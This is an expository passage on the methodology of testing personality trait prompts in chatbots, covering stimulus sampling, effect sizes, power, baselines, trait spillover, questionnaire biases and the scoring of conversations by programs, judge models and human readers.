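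Some of the spread among raters is measurement error. Han and Lee treat a score on a manipulation check as the true level of the attribute plus random error. A longer questionnaire or several raters per conversation would reduce this error and so raise d, even though the chatbots hadn't changed. But extra raters can't remove real differences between conversations, such as those caused by the scenario.

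### One hundred runs of one prompt

A researcher can run the outgoing planner 100 times in a few minutes, but whether the results count as a sample of 100 depends on the claim. For a company that will release this exact prompt, 100 runs are good evidence of how it behaves. For conclusions about extraversion in general, it is a mistake to count them as 100 prompts, because they all share one wording.

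The size of the mistake is easy to calculate. Suppose scores vary between adjective sets with an SD of 0.3 and between runs of the same prompt with an SD of 0.2. For k adjective sets with m runs each, the standard error of a condition's mean is

√[ 0.3²/k + 0.2²/(k × m) ]

With one adjective set and 100 runs, the standard error is 0.30. A researcher who treats the runs as independent prompts will ignore the first term and report 0.02, which is 15 times too small. The researcher couldn't detect this error from the data, because one adjective set gives no information about how much adjective sets differ. More runs of the same prompt would hardly help, because they wouldn't reduce the 0.3 for wording. Dividing the same 100 runs among ten adjective sets would lower the true standard error to about 0.10.

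The remedy is to use many examples of a treatment instead of one, which experimenters call stimulus sampling. Highhouse discusses it in *Designing Experiments That Generalize* (2009), a paper on organisational research. He argues that critics of experiments worry too much about who took part and whether the setting looked realistic, and should pay more attention to whether the treatment was valid, representative and strong. A single trait prompt can easily be strong without being representative.

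### Separating the sources

A researcher can find out how much each source contributes by using a crossed design, in which the sources appear in many combinations. For example, a study could run ten adjective sets per condition through the same eight travel scenarios and have every rater judge several conversations from different sets and scenarios. If each adjective set had its own scenario, nobody could tell whether a high score was due to the adjectives or the scenario.

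The standard analysis is a mixed model:

rating = β₀ + β₁ × condition + adjective set + scenario + rater + residual

Condition is coded 0 for low and 1 for high, so β₁ is the mean shift. It is a fixed effect, a single number the researcher wants to estimate. The next three terms are random effects. The model treats the ten adjective sets as a sample from all the sets someone might have written, and estimates how much such sets vary. It does the same for scenarios and raters. The residual is the remaining variation, including sampling randomness. The uncertainty around β₁ then reflects the number of adjective sets as well as the number of runs.

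This basic version assumes that the prompt has the same effect in every scenario, which is doubtful for neuroticism because it may hardly show when a trip goes smoothly. The researcher can add a term that lets the prompt's effect, β₁, vary by scenario, but two or three scenarios are too few to estimate how much the effect varies across scenarios in general.

If each person rates both an outgoing and a reserved planner, differences in how harshly people rate cancel out and the estimate of β₁ becomes more precise. But seeing both versions also makes the contrast obvious. Real users normally see only one, so this design may exaggerate how much of the difference they would notice.

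### How large a shift counts as success

Researchers have judged trait prompts by several kinds of threshold, and the invented example passes some of them and fails others.

The simplest way to judge a shift is to set a threshold in raw scale points. Zou and colleagues, for example, used cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.5 points, and a shift of 1.4 is well above both. Such a cut-off means the same thing whether the scores are consistent or scattered. However, researchers need to justify why half a point matters, and half a point on one questionnaire may not equal half a point on another.

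The psychologist Jacob Cohen called a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. He offered these benchmarks as a fallback for researchers with no better standard, and they came from studies of people, who vary widely. They work badly for chatbots that answer questionnaires. With the pooled SD of 0.063 from the shrunken example, a shift of 0.05 points gives a d of about 0.8, which counts as large, though no user would notice it.

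A target band is the range of scores each condition should reach, for instance 4 or above for high and 2 or below for low. The outgoing planner just qualifies with 4.0, but the reserved planner fails with 2.6, which is only a little below the middle of the scale. Neither the shift nor d shows whether a condition lands in its band. Bands are useful to a product designer who has promised customers a reserved assistant, but matter less to an experimenter who only needs the two conditions to differ.

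The most defensible threshold is usually a smallest effect of interest that the researcher can justify and chooses before collecting data. A pilot study can help set it by finding the smallest shift at which people reliably pick out the more outgoing of two planners. Suppose this threshold is 0.5 points. In the example, the 95% confidence interval for the measured shift (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) runs from 0.47 to 2.33. The t-test shows that the prompt had some effect, but because the interval extends slightly below 0.5, the data don't rule out an effect too small to matter.

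A researcher can use the same threshold in an equivalence test to argue that an effect is negligible. A non-significant t-test can't show this, since any study with few enough participants will produce one. For the equivalence test, the researcher calculates a 90% confidence interval for the effect and checks that it lies entirely between −0.5 and 0.5, which rules out effects as large as the threshold in either direction.

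### What small samples can detect

Power is the probability that a study will find a statistically significant result if the effect is real. Researchers often aim for 80%. To reach that when comparing two equal groups at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs roughly 16 / d² observations in each group. The table gives more exact figures.

| Ratings per condition | Smallest true d detectable with 80% power |
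|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 0.9 |
| 64 | 0.5 |
| 393 | 0.2 |

These figures assume that the ratings are independent. Ten questionnaire runs per condition were more than enough for Eder and colleagues' discussion partners because d was about 15, but ten human ratings per condition would miss most effects of ordinary size. For the part of the study with human participants, the team assumed a d of 0.2, calculated that they needed about 900 people and recruited 1,000.

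Small studies also exaggerate the effects they find. With ten ratings per condition, a result reaches significance only if the observed d is at least 0.94. If the true d is 0.5, any significant result in the right direction overstates it by almost a factor of two. When a paper tests five traits on several tasks with ten raters in each cell and highlights the significant cells, the highlighted effects are likely to be smaller in a larger study.

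### Why a baseline is needed

The gap between the high and low prompts can come entirely from one of them. When an unprompted chatbot already scores the maximum, as GPT-4o does on agreeableness, only the low prompt can change the score. Suppose five more people try the planner without a trait prompt and rate it 4, 4, 4, 3 and 4, a mean of 3.8. Of the 1.4-point shift, 0.2 points then come from the high prompt raising the rating and 1.2 from the low prompt lowering it. The planner was already outgoing, so the experiment mainly tested the effect of making it reserved.

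Social desirability bias may make this pattern more common. *The Personality Trap* (2026), a study of personas written by language models, cites evidence that models from several families shift their Big Five answers towards the socially desirable end once they can infer that someone is evaluating them.

Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, measured every change from an unprompted baseline. They tried to raise each trait in two small open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B and LLaMA-3-8B, and used a classifier to score the results from 0 to 1. Prompts with examples raised extraversion by 0.91 and 0.94, but openness by only 0.24 and 0.17. Fine-tuning did no better on openness, and Handa and colleagues attribute the difficulty to models being "naturally open". Without the baseline, such small gains could look like a fault in the prompts. Prompts for low openness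 might have had a large effect, because the score had much further to fall than to rise.

The baseline also has to be a fair comparison. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?*, a psychology paper on experiments that make people feel more or less in control, lists an unsuitable control condition as a threat to validity. For the travel planner, a model with no system prompt would be an unsuitable baseline because it would lack the task instructions as well as the trait prompt.

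### A trait-by-trait table

A baseline doesn't reveal whether a prompt for one trait also shifts others. To detect that, a researcher needs to measure traits that should not change as well as the target trait. Psychologists call the first kind of evidence discriminant and the second convergent.

Experimenters have neglected discriminant evidence for decades. Perdue and Summers (1986), in *Checking the Success of Manipulations in Marketing Experiments*, reviewed 34 marketing experiments and found that most researchers knew about manipulation checks but few systematically looked for confounding, where the treatment also changes something else. Chester and Lasko (2021), in *Construct Validation of Experimental Manipulations in Social Psychology*, found similar habits when they coded 348 manipulations from one year of a leading journal. Researchers had created the vast majority for the study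 at hand, and about two fifths rested solely on face validity, meaning that they looked as if they should work. Most of the manipulation checks were a single question. Chester and Lasko recommend estimating how each manipulation affects several related constructs as well as the intended one.

For trait prompts, this means measuring all five traits every time. With a high and a low prompt for each trait, the results fit into a five-by-five table. The figures below are invented mean shifts in perceived scores (the high prompt's score minus the low prompt's) and include the 1.4 points from the example.

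| Trait in the prompt | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | **0.9** | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.1 | **1.2** | 0.0 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Extraversion | 0.4 | −0.1 | **1.4** | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| Agreeableness | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | **1.6** | −0.6 |
| Neuroticism | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.5 | −0.6 | **1.1** |

The bold diagonal shows the intended effects, and the other cells show spillover. In the extraversion row, the prompt also made the planner seem more agreeable, by more than half as much as it made it seem outgoing. If users trusted the outgoing planner more, its agreeableness might be the reason. This spillover is serious because, in the agreeableness column, the prompt written to change that trait moved it only twice as much as the extraversion prompt did.

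*Relation- and Task-Oriented Roles as Antecedents of Ethical Leadership*, a management study, includes such a comparison. About 100 people read a description of a boss called David, who was either considerate or inconsiderate towards staff and either good or bad at organising their work. Whether David was described as considerate explained most of the variation in how much people thought he cared about relationships (partial η² = 0.81, where 1 would mean all of it). Whether he was described as good at organising also affected that judgement (partial η² = 0.05). The paper treats this spillover as minor, partly because the F value for the intended effect was almost 80 times as large.

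That ratio makes the spillover look a little smaller than it was, because F grows with the square of the difference between means. A ratio of 80 in F corresponds to a ratio of only about 9 in the mean shifts. For judgements of how much David cared about tasks, the intended F was 22 times the spillover F, so the unintended shift was about a fifth of the intended one. The wording may explain some of this spillover, since the badly organised David "wants to overwhelm" his employees with unachievable standards, which sounds unkind as well as disorganised.

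Eder and colleagues found that their extraversion prompt also raised agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness and lowered neuroticism. They point out that these traits tend to go together in people. This spillover may suit someone who wants a realistic extravert, but it is a problem for an experiment on what extraversion does, because the other four traits could also explain the results. Handa and colleagues found a similar overlap between openness and conscientiousness when they tried to adjust traits inside a model, and had to filter their data to separate the two.

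The table can mislead in two ways. A trait already at the end of its scale can't move any further, so a small number may mean only that the trait had little room to change. Also, people who like a chatbot tend to rate it well on everything, which would make a difference in one trait look like a difference in every trait in the row. Scoring the text separately, with each rater judging only one trait, would help show whether this has happened.

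Researchers also need an equivalence test before they can call the small numbers in the table zero. The extraversion prompt shifted perceived conscientiousness by −0.1. With five raters per condition, and ratings as scattered as those for extraversion, the 90% confidence interval runs from −0.84 to 0.64, so the spillover could be half as large as the intended effect. To show that it is smaller than 0.3 points, the researcher would need about 56 raters per condition, even if the estimate stayed at −0.1.

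## Personality questionnaires answered by the chatbot

A program can give an inventory to a prompted chatbot by sending the model a separate request for each statement. For the reserved travel planner, one request might contain:

1. the trait prompt ("You are extremely reserved, extremely quiet...")
2. an instruction to rate how well the next statement describes it
3. one statement, such as "I am the life of the party"
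4. the permitted answers, from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate)

The program stores the chatbot's numerical answer, sends the next statement in a fresh request, and calculates the trait scores at the end. It then runs the whole questionnaire again to measure how much the scores vary.

Serapio-García and colleagues presented each statement separately so that the order of the statements and the model's earlier answers couldn't affect the result. This also kept the input short, which matters because models tend to do worse on long inputs and the main inventory has 300 items. The drawback is that the test is unlike a real conversation, in which the trait prompt may come thousands of words before the user's question.

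Researchers can have the chatbot write a reply and use a program to find the digit in it, or they can compare the probabilities that the model gives to "1", "2" and so on as the next piece of text and record the most likely. Serapio-García and colleagues used the second method, which produces an answer even when the chatbot would have refused to give one in conversation. Because this method gives the same answer each time an identical request is repeated, they varied the request. They combined 50 biographies, five ways of introducing the statement and five ways of presenting the possible answers to make 1,250 versions of each of 419 statements, which produced more than half a million answers per model.

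### Eighteen models, nine levels

Before trying to change any trait, Serapio-García and colleagues tested whether 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families answered consistently enough for their answers to be worth scoring. One reliability measure was Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to one trait's statements rise and fall together (the maximum is 1). For PaLM 62B, which was trained only to continue text, alpha ranged from −0.55 to 0.67, depending on the trait. For Flan-PaLM 62B, a model of the same size that was also trained to follow instructions, the reliability measures averaged in the mid to high 0.90s.

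They also compared scores from the 300-item IPIP-NEO and 44-item BFI questionnaires. The average correlation was 0.90 for both Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, 0.28 for Mistral 7B Instruct and about zero for the Llama 2 models without instruction training. *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, the peer-reviewed version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, likewise concludes that the evidence is stronger for larger models and instruction-trained models.

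The team then tried the nine-level adjective prompts on the twelve most reliable models. In eleven of them, the requested level and the measured score had an average rank correlation of at least 0.80. But a rank correlation only shows whether the scores come in the right order. A model whose score rose slightly at each level, from 2.9 at the lowest to 3.1 at the highest, would get a perfect correlation even though the prompts had barely changed its score.

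The difference between scores at the lowest and highest prompted levels is more informative. It can be at most 4 points. Flan-PaLM 540B averaged 3.67 across the five traits, and GPT-4o averaged at least 3. The smallest models reached about 2 at best, and Mistral 7B Instruct reached only 0.78.

Setting all five traits at once was harder for every model. When the prompt dealt only with agreeableness, the median score of Flan-PaLM 8B rose from 2.37 at the lowest level to 4.12 at the highest. When the prompt also set the other four traits, the score rose only from 2.88 to 3.52. Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o did best, with average shifts of at least 2.5 points per trait. But GPT-4o mini did better on extraversion despite being smaller. Its extraversion score shifted by 3.42 points, more than GPT-4o's.

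Prompts targeting one trait had a moderate effect on the others in Flan-PaLMChilla, a version of Flan-PaLM 62B and the model that Serapio-García and colleagues show in most detail. Its median openness score stayed near 3 when prompts targeted other traits. Its conscientiousness and neuroticism scores changed more, but always less than when prompts targeted them directly.

### Low, medium and high on GPT-4o

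Rahman and Desai tested whether their Trait Modulation Keys could also produce medium levels of a trait. They prompted GPT-4o with all 243 combinations of low, medium and high across the five traits, and scored its answers to the Mini-IPIP. They divided the 1 to 5 scale into three equal bands, with low below 2.33 and high above 3.67. Of the 1,215 trait scores, 1,122 (92.3%) fell in the intended band.

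The prompts hit the target for 92% of the 1,215 levels overall. They hit it for all 810 levels set to high or low. All 93 misses were among the 405 set to medium, a miss rate of 23%.

All the misses were within half a point of the band, and the short questionnaire probably explains some of them. With only four items per trait, raising one answer by one point raises the score by 0.25, which is enough to move a medium score of 3.5 into the high band. A longer questionnaire would show whether GPT-4o really overshoots or the scoring steps are too coarse.

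The three chatbots that Rahman and Desai later gave to users did slightly better. In 40 runs each, the all-low and all-high versions always scored within the target band, and the all-medium version did so for 180 of 200 trait scores. They also tested the keys on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Across both models, the share of scores within the band ranged from 83.3% for emotional stability to 96.5% for extraversion.

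### Scores without a trait prompt

Rahman and Desai also gave the Mini-IPIP to four models without their keys, 30 times each. The table shows the means, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Trait | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek Chat V3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.68 (0.20) | 4.86 (0.25) | 4.03 (0.18) | 4.63 (0.17) |
| Conscientiousness | 4.33 (0.24) | 4.56 (0.24) | 3.73 (0.09) | 4.26 (0.22) |
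| Extraversion | 3.65 (0.25) | 3.41 (0.36) | 3.26 (0.05) | 3.70 (0.17) |
| Agreeableness | 5.00 (0.00) | 4.64 (0.13) | 4.80 (0.25) | 4.77 (0.15) |
| Emotional stability | 4.38 (0.23) | 4.47 (0.20) | 4.00 (0.09) | 4.03 (0.15) |

All four models' questionnaire answers describe them as kind, calm, curious and organised, but only moderately sociable. GPT-4o already has the maximum agreeableness score, but a high-agreeableness prompt might still make it warmer in conversation.

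The baselines also change what "high" and "low" mean in the experiment with users. Rahman and Desai report that the most common scores under their prompts were 1 for low, 3 for medium and 5 for high. Measured against those scores, unprompted GPT-4o differs by an average of 0.6 points per trait from the all-high chatbot, 1.4 from the all-medium one and 3.4 from the all-low one. By these scores, the high condition was fairly close to ordinary GPT-4o, and closer than the medium condition.

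### Two checks of extraversion prompts

Two research teams ran what looks like the same check and got very different results. Eder and colleagues' check on GPT-5 found a very large d of 15.44. The other check, in *The influence of persona and conversational task on social interactions* (Kroczek, May and colleagues, 2024), tested prompts for Moritz, a character people met in virtual reality. A small open model, SauerkrautLM-7b-HerO, generated his lines. One prompt made him very sociable and talkative, and the other made him reserved and fond of being alone.

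The questionnaires use different scales, so the raw shifts in score aren't comparable. BFI-2 scores run from 1 to 5. Kroczek and colleagues used the NEO-FFI-30, a 30-item version of the NEO-FFI, but don't state its range. The NEO-FFI-30 has six items per trait, and NEO-FFI answers are normally scored from 0 to 4, which would give a range of 0 to 24. The results support this, because the extraverted Moritz averaged 5.44 for agreeableness, and the lowest possible score would be 6 if answers were scored from 1 to 5.

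| | Eder and colleagues | Kroczek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5-chat-latest | SauerkrautLM-7b-HerO |
| Range of scores | 1 to 5 | 0 to 24 |
| Runs per condition | 10 | 100 |
| Extraverted prompt, mean (SD) | 5.00 (0.00) | 12.81 (4.21) |
| Introverted prompt, mean (SD) | 1.27 (0.34) | 7.87 (3.09) |
| Shift as a share of the range | 93% | 21% |
| Reported d | 15.44 | 1.36 |

The first effect is 11 times as large as the second when measured by d, but four and a half times as large when measured as a share of the scale. The rest of the gap in d comes from how little GPT-5's answers varied.

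A d of 1.36 is large by the usual benchmarks for people, and Kroczek and colleagues treat the check as a success. However, the extraverted Moritz scored barely above the midpoint of 12. Judging by these scores, the prompts produced one introverted character and one average one, and without a baseline we can't tell which prompt caused the difference.

The models are an obvious explanation for the difference, since small models also did badly in the tests by Serapio-García and colleagues, but the prompts and settings also differed. The extraverted Moritz ran at a temperature of 0.4 and the introverted one at 0.2. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, so the higher setting may be why the extraverted version's scores were more scattered. Because the temperatures differed, the check can't separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the temperature.

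The spillover into agreeableness went in opposite directions. GPT-5's extravert scored higher than its introvert, though Eder and colleagues show the size of the difference only in a graph. With Moritz, the introvert scored higher, by 7.70 to 5.44 (d = 0.74). That unintended shift is almost half the size of the intended one. Neuroticism was nearly identical in the two versions, and the small differences in conscientiousness and openness were not statistically significant.

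### Circularity

A chatbot can score high on a trait by repeating its instructions, especially when the prompt and the questionnaire share wording. Eder and colleagues took keywords for their prompt from the extraversion statements of the BFI-2 and then tested the prompt with the same questionnaire. "Talkative" is on the 104-word list for extraversion, and the BFI includes the statement "I see myself as someone who is talkative". *FATE-5* (2026), a paper on setting traits at precise levels, points out that the standard inventories may also be in the models' training data.

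One remedy is to test with questions that the prompt doesn't answer directly. *FATE-5* uses one set of inventories to train its models and another to evaluate them, and adds a test on dialogues. Rahman and Desai gave GPT-4o further questionnaires about aggression, mood, values and creativity. Some answers changed as psychologists would expect. Across the 243 combinations, measured agreeableness correlated at −0.83 with physical aggression, and openness at 0.96 with confidence in one's own creativity.

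A few of the results are inconsistent with theory, although Rahman and Desai consider the whole set consistent. Conscientiousness should go with valuing achievement, but the correlation was only 0.12. Agreeable people are less angry, but the correlation between agreeableness and anger was −0.03. The correlation between emotional stability and anger was −0.98, so emotional stability accounts for 96% of the variation in anger and leaves almost nothing for agreeableness to explain. GPT-4o seems to have gone beyond the literal words of the prompt, but it also seems to have based each answer on whichever part of the prompt was most relevant, whereas in people a feeling such as anger is related to more than one trait.

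All of these are questionnaires, so a habit of answering questionnaires in a certain way could affect every one of them. Because of this concern, Serapio-García and colleagues compared the scores with text that the models wrote.

Circularity is a limited problem for a manipulation check. The questionnaire still shows that the model can apply the instruction to dozens of statements, many of them worded differently from the prompt. It can't show whether the model still follows the instruction when nobody is asking about personality, so a pass is weak evidence that the prompt will work in use. A failure suggests either that the prompt is weak or that the model can't answer questionnaires properly, and either is worth knowing before recruiting participants.

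### Agreement and social desirability

Some models tend to agree with a statement regardless of its content. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) measured this tendency in 56 models by calculating each trait score twice, once from the ordinary statements and once from the reverse-scored ones. Suppose a chatbot's true level is *T* and its tendency to agree adds *b* to every answer. The ordinary statements then give *T* + *b* and the reversed ones *T* − *b*, so the two scores differ by 2*b*. If a chatbot scores 4.4 on the ordinary statements and 3.0 on the reversed ones, the bias is 0.7 and the corrected score is 3.7.

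The paper concludes that this bias, rather than an underlying trait, explains why models' answers seem consistent. Models' difficulty with negation wasn't the reason, although reversed statements often contain a "not". Leaving out the statements with negations changed the correlations between the two kinds of score by at most 0.08.

Reverse scoring answers this objection when a trait prompt has a large effect. To score 5.00 for extraversion, GPT-5 had to agree strongly with the statements describing an extravert and disagree strongly with those describing an introvert.

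The shift in Moritz's answers is smaller, so a greater readiness to agree could more easily explain it. If the extraverted version agreed more readily with every statement, its score would rise on any trait with mostly ordinary statements and fall on any trait with mostly reversed ones. That could explain why extraversion went up and agreeableness went down, and might also explain why this version scored only 5.44 out of 24 for agreeableness, a trait on which most chatbots score close to the maximum. This is speculation, because the published averages combine both kinds of statement. Researchers could easily settle such questions by reporting the two kinds separately.

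Another bias, social desirability, favours answers that make the respondent look good. According to Zierahn and colleagues, most studies find that models score high on openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism, with mixed results for extraversion. The four baselines above fit this pattern. Part of it may be accurate, since developers train chatbots to behave this way.

### Sensitivity to wording

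Small changes to a question can change a model's answer. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens with the BFI. It tested GPT-3.5 and seven open models with between two and eight billion parameters. Reversing the order of the answer options changed 62% of the answers, using different instructions changed 37%, and paraphrasing the statement changed 23%.

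These are small or old models, and a trait prompt may make their answers more stable by giving them a definite trait to express. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that giving models a persona made their self-reports more stable from one session to the next. With personas, Cronbach's alpha on the BFI, averaged over 11 models, was between 0.79 and 0.86 for the five traits, about the same as for people. Although reliable, these scores hardly predicted what the models did in other tasks.

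Varying the question is still a sensible precaution, but studies of trait prompts often skip it. Serapio-García and colleagues used 25 combinations of instruction and answer format to test the models' reliability, but only one to test the nine levels.

### Five traits in people and in models

Someone who agrees with one extraversion statement tends to agree with the others, but those answers are much less useful for predicting their answers on conscientiousness. Statisticians call this pattern a factor structure. If a model's answers don't follow it, an "extraversion score" averages answers to statements that may not measure the same trait in the model.

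Zierahn and colleagues cite Sühr and colleagues, who found that models' answers differ from people's in this structural way, so the same score may not mean the same thing for a model as for a person. Results from Serapio-García and colleagues also suggest that some models' answers separate the traits less clearly than others'. They required the correlation between a trait's scores on the two inventories to exceed that trait's correlations with the other four by an average of 0.40. GPT-4o met this threshold with an average difference of 0.48, but GPT-4o mini reached 0.38 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.28.

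Under the Trait Modulation Keys, GPT-4o scored 0.92 on a similar measure. The study's design produced this apparently much better structure. Rahman and Desai used every combination of trait levels equally often, so the five traits were unrelated in the prompts, and a model that followed the prompts would give unrelated scores. The figure is evidence of excellent control, but it doesn't measure how traits go together in GPT-4o without instructions.

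A researcher who only wants to know whether two prompts differ in effect can still use a questionnaire with a faulty structure, because both versions of the chatbot answer the same statements. The faulty structure becomes a problem when testing for spillover, where a prompt for one trait also changes another. If some agreeableness statements behave like extraversion statements in a particular model, a prompt for extraversion will appear to change agreeableness even if it changed only extraversion. Checking the answers to individual statements would reveal this.

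### Scenarios instead of self-description

Lee and colleagues responded to these problems with a new test, TRAIT, in which the chatbot says what to do in a situation and never has to describe itself. They started with 71 statements from the BFI and from a questionnaire on three darker traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy). They used GPT-4 to expand these into 1,600 descriptions of behaviour and then to combine each description with five everyday situations from a large database of common-sense knowledge, which made 8,000 questions.

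One question on extraversion is what someone should do if they walk to clear their mind but find that inviting friends makes the walks sociable instead of peaceful. Two of the four options are sociable, such as inviting a new friend to a mindfulness class, and two are solitary, such as starting to walk alone. The score, from 0 to 100, is based on the probability the model assigns to the options at the high end of the trait. The researchers presented the options in two orders and averaged the results to cancel out any preference for a position in the list. Two psychology professionals correctly identified which end of the trait an option represented for 97.5% of a sample of 200.

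The new format reduced some of the problems. When the eight models could answer freely, they refused 54% of the BFI's questions but only 3% of TRAIT's. Changing the order of the options altered 34% of the answers to TRAIT, compared with 62% for the BFI. Paraphrasing the questions altered 25% of the answers, which was no better than before.

Trait prompts also had clearer effects on TRAIT than on the BFI. In Lee and colleagues' tests, prompts for a high or low trait level moved the score in the requested direction in 77.5% of cases on TRAIT but only 45% on the BFI. The BFI result contrasts with Rahman and Desai's near-perfect control of GPT-4o, probably in large part because Lee and colleagues' sample included small models.

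A separate experiment scored four models, with 100 meaning that the model always chose options matching its prompt. With the dark traits included, GPT-4 averaged 95.2, GPT-3.5 88.3 and Llama2-7B-chat 73.3. High neuroticism was among the hardest levels to produce, averaging 72.3 across the models, and low conscientiousness was also difficult. A chatbot seems less useful or less pleasant at these levels, which fits the idea that its training makes them harder to produce.

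Lee and colleagues' comparison of Llama2-7B with Tulu2-7B-SFT, a version of it with instruction training, supports this. The trained version scored 22.9 points higher on agreeableness and 22.9 points lower on extraversion. The questions in their test don't ask the chatbot to praise itself, so the high agreeableness on ordinary questionnaires is probably not just self-flattery.

TRAIT also has weaknesses. GPT-4 wrote the questions, which may have made it easier for it to identify the intended answers. The test is still circular, because the prompts included explanations of the traits from the BFI, which also supplied many of the original statements. The walking question is a request for advice, and a sociable adviser might well tell a tired person to walk alone, which TRAIT would count as introversion.

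The answers also depended heavily on the situation. For extraversion, 53% of the descriptions produced a three-to-two split when tested on the same model in five different scenarios. So a chatbot with a middling score may be sociable in some situations and solitary in others, which the average doesn't show. Other researchers have written statements specifically for language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) tested such a questionnaire and still found a gap between what models report and what they do.

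## Conversations scored by programs, language models and outside readers

A chatbot can strongly agree that it is talkative and then answer a question about hotels in three plain sentences. To check for this, a researcher has to score what the chatbot writes when nobody is asking about its personality. A program can count certain kinds of words, a judge model can rate the transcript, or people who took no part in the conversation can rate it.

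Suppose the travel planner is prompted to show high neuroticism and writes, "You have forty minutes to change planes. I'm not worried, but check the gate twice, and then once more." A word-counting program ignores the "not" and counts "worried" as a sign of anxiety. Without "I'm not worried", the program would find no anxiety, although the advice would sound just as anxious. A judge model or a human reader would probably notice the anxiety in both versions, but they have other weaknesses.

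*LMLPA* describes a test that turns BFI statements into open questions and uses a language model to score the written answers. This removes the numbered options, whose order affects models' answers, but the chatbot is still taking a personality test rather than helping a user with a task.

### Word counts and classifiers

Researchers usually count words with LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a program whose dictionaries sort words into categories such as anxiety ("worry", "fear"), affiliation ("we", "help") and achievement ("work", "better"). It reports the share of a text's words that fall into each category. Researchers then test whether chatbots prompted to be high in a trait use more words from the categories associated with that trait in people's writing than chatbots prompted to be low in it.

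Word counting is transparent, and the same text always gets the same score. But it misses many of the ways a trait shows in a task. A planner that sets out a trip hour by hour shows conscientiousness through the order of its sentences, which a word count ignores. The topic also affects the score, because a conversation about a cancelled flight will contain more negative words than one about a museum, whatever the trait prompt.

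A classifier is a program that learns from texts whose authors have taken a personality test. It can use context as well as single words, but chatbots may not write much like the people it learned from. Jayakumar, Dash and Mukherjee (2025), in *Large Language Model Agent Personality and Response Appropriateness*, used a classifier trained on Reddit comments to score an introverted and an extraverted chatbot that explained the poem "Dover Beach". The classifier's five trait scores add up to 1, so when one rises, the others must fall. The scores would therefore show spillover even if the prompt had changed only its target trait.

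### Judge models and outside readers

A judge model receives the transcript, a short definition of each trait and a rating scale. The prompt often asks for a reason with each score and tells the judge to choose 3 out of 5 when the evidence is weak. This default is sensible, but a 3 for neuroticism can then mean either that the planner was moderately anxious or that nothing went wrong on the trip to show how anxious the planner was.

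Human readers are the more natural standard for a claim that people can see the trait. But they are slow and expensive, and they often disagree, so a study needs several per transcript. Because their only job is to judge personality, they may also notice things that a user busy booking a flight would miss, but a rude reply probably feels ruder to the user who receives it.

### PersonaLLM

*PersonaLLM* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an early study, used all these kinds of scorer except the trained classifier. It prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with every combination of high and low on the five traits. Each one-sentence prompt had an adjective for each trait, such as "introverted" or "antagonistic". Ten runs of each of the 32 profiles produced 320 personas per model. On the BFI, the high and low GPT-4 personas differed by a d of 4.2 to 6.3, depending on the trait.

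Each persona then wrote a personal story of about 800 words, with instructions not to mention its traits. A check against a word list still found explicit references to them in 97% of GPT-3.5's stories and 32% of GPT-4's.

The team compared word counts in the stories with those in essays by 2,467 people who had rated their own personalities. The human essays had 135 statistically significant links between a trait and a LIWC category, such as neuroticism with anxiety words. GPT-4's stories matched 66 of these links and GPT-3.5's matched 42. GPT-3.5 matched more links than GPT-4 for extraversion and agreeableness, but only 2 of the 36 for openness and 1 of the 31 for conscientiousness.

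The team chose 32 GPT-4 stories for people to rate, one per profile, that didn't name any traits. Five people judged each story, and only some of them knew that a language model had written it. The table shows the correlation between the readers' ratings and the personas' BFI scores.

| Trait | Readers not told about the AI | Readers told |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Agreeableness | 0.33 | 0.32 |
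| Conscientiousness | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Neuroticism | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Openness | 0.22 | Not significant |

When readers didn't know that an AI had written the stories, their individual ratings fell on the correct side, high or low, 68% of the time for extraversion and about half the time for the other traits. The majority view of each story's readers was correct more often, at 84% for extraversion and 69% for agreeableness.

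These models date from June 2023, and newer ones may write more revealing stories. Openness had the largest effect on GPT-4's answers to the BFI questionnaire (d = 6.30), but readers found it the hardest trait to see in the stories. The "told" column is the better guide for chatbots, because users normally know they are talking to one.

### Trait prompts combined with roles and styles

A story gives a character 800 words to show itself. A working chatbot has a job to do as well, and Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026), in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, measured how much the job matters. They varied three parts of GPT-5.2's prompt:

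- **Personality:** high on one of the Big Five, or no trait mentioned (the baseline)
- **Role:** a chat partner, a salesperson in an electronics shop or a customer there
- **Style:** as emotional as possible, as rational as possible, or no instruction

This makes 54 combinations. For each, the team generated 20 ten-turn conversations with a second chatbot that had a role but no personality or style instruction. Replies could be at most 40 words. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the first chatbot on all five traits.

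The table shows how much of the variation in each trait's scores came from each part of the prompt, measured by ω² (0 means none and 1 means all). Each row compares the baseline with the prompt for that trait. The rows don't add up to 1, because the parts also interact and some variation is random.

| Trait scored | Trait prompt | Role | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
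| Conscientiousness | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Extraversion | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Agreeableness | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Neuroticism | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

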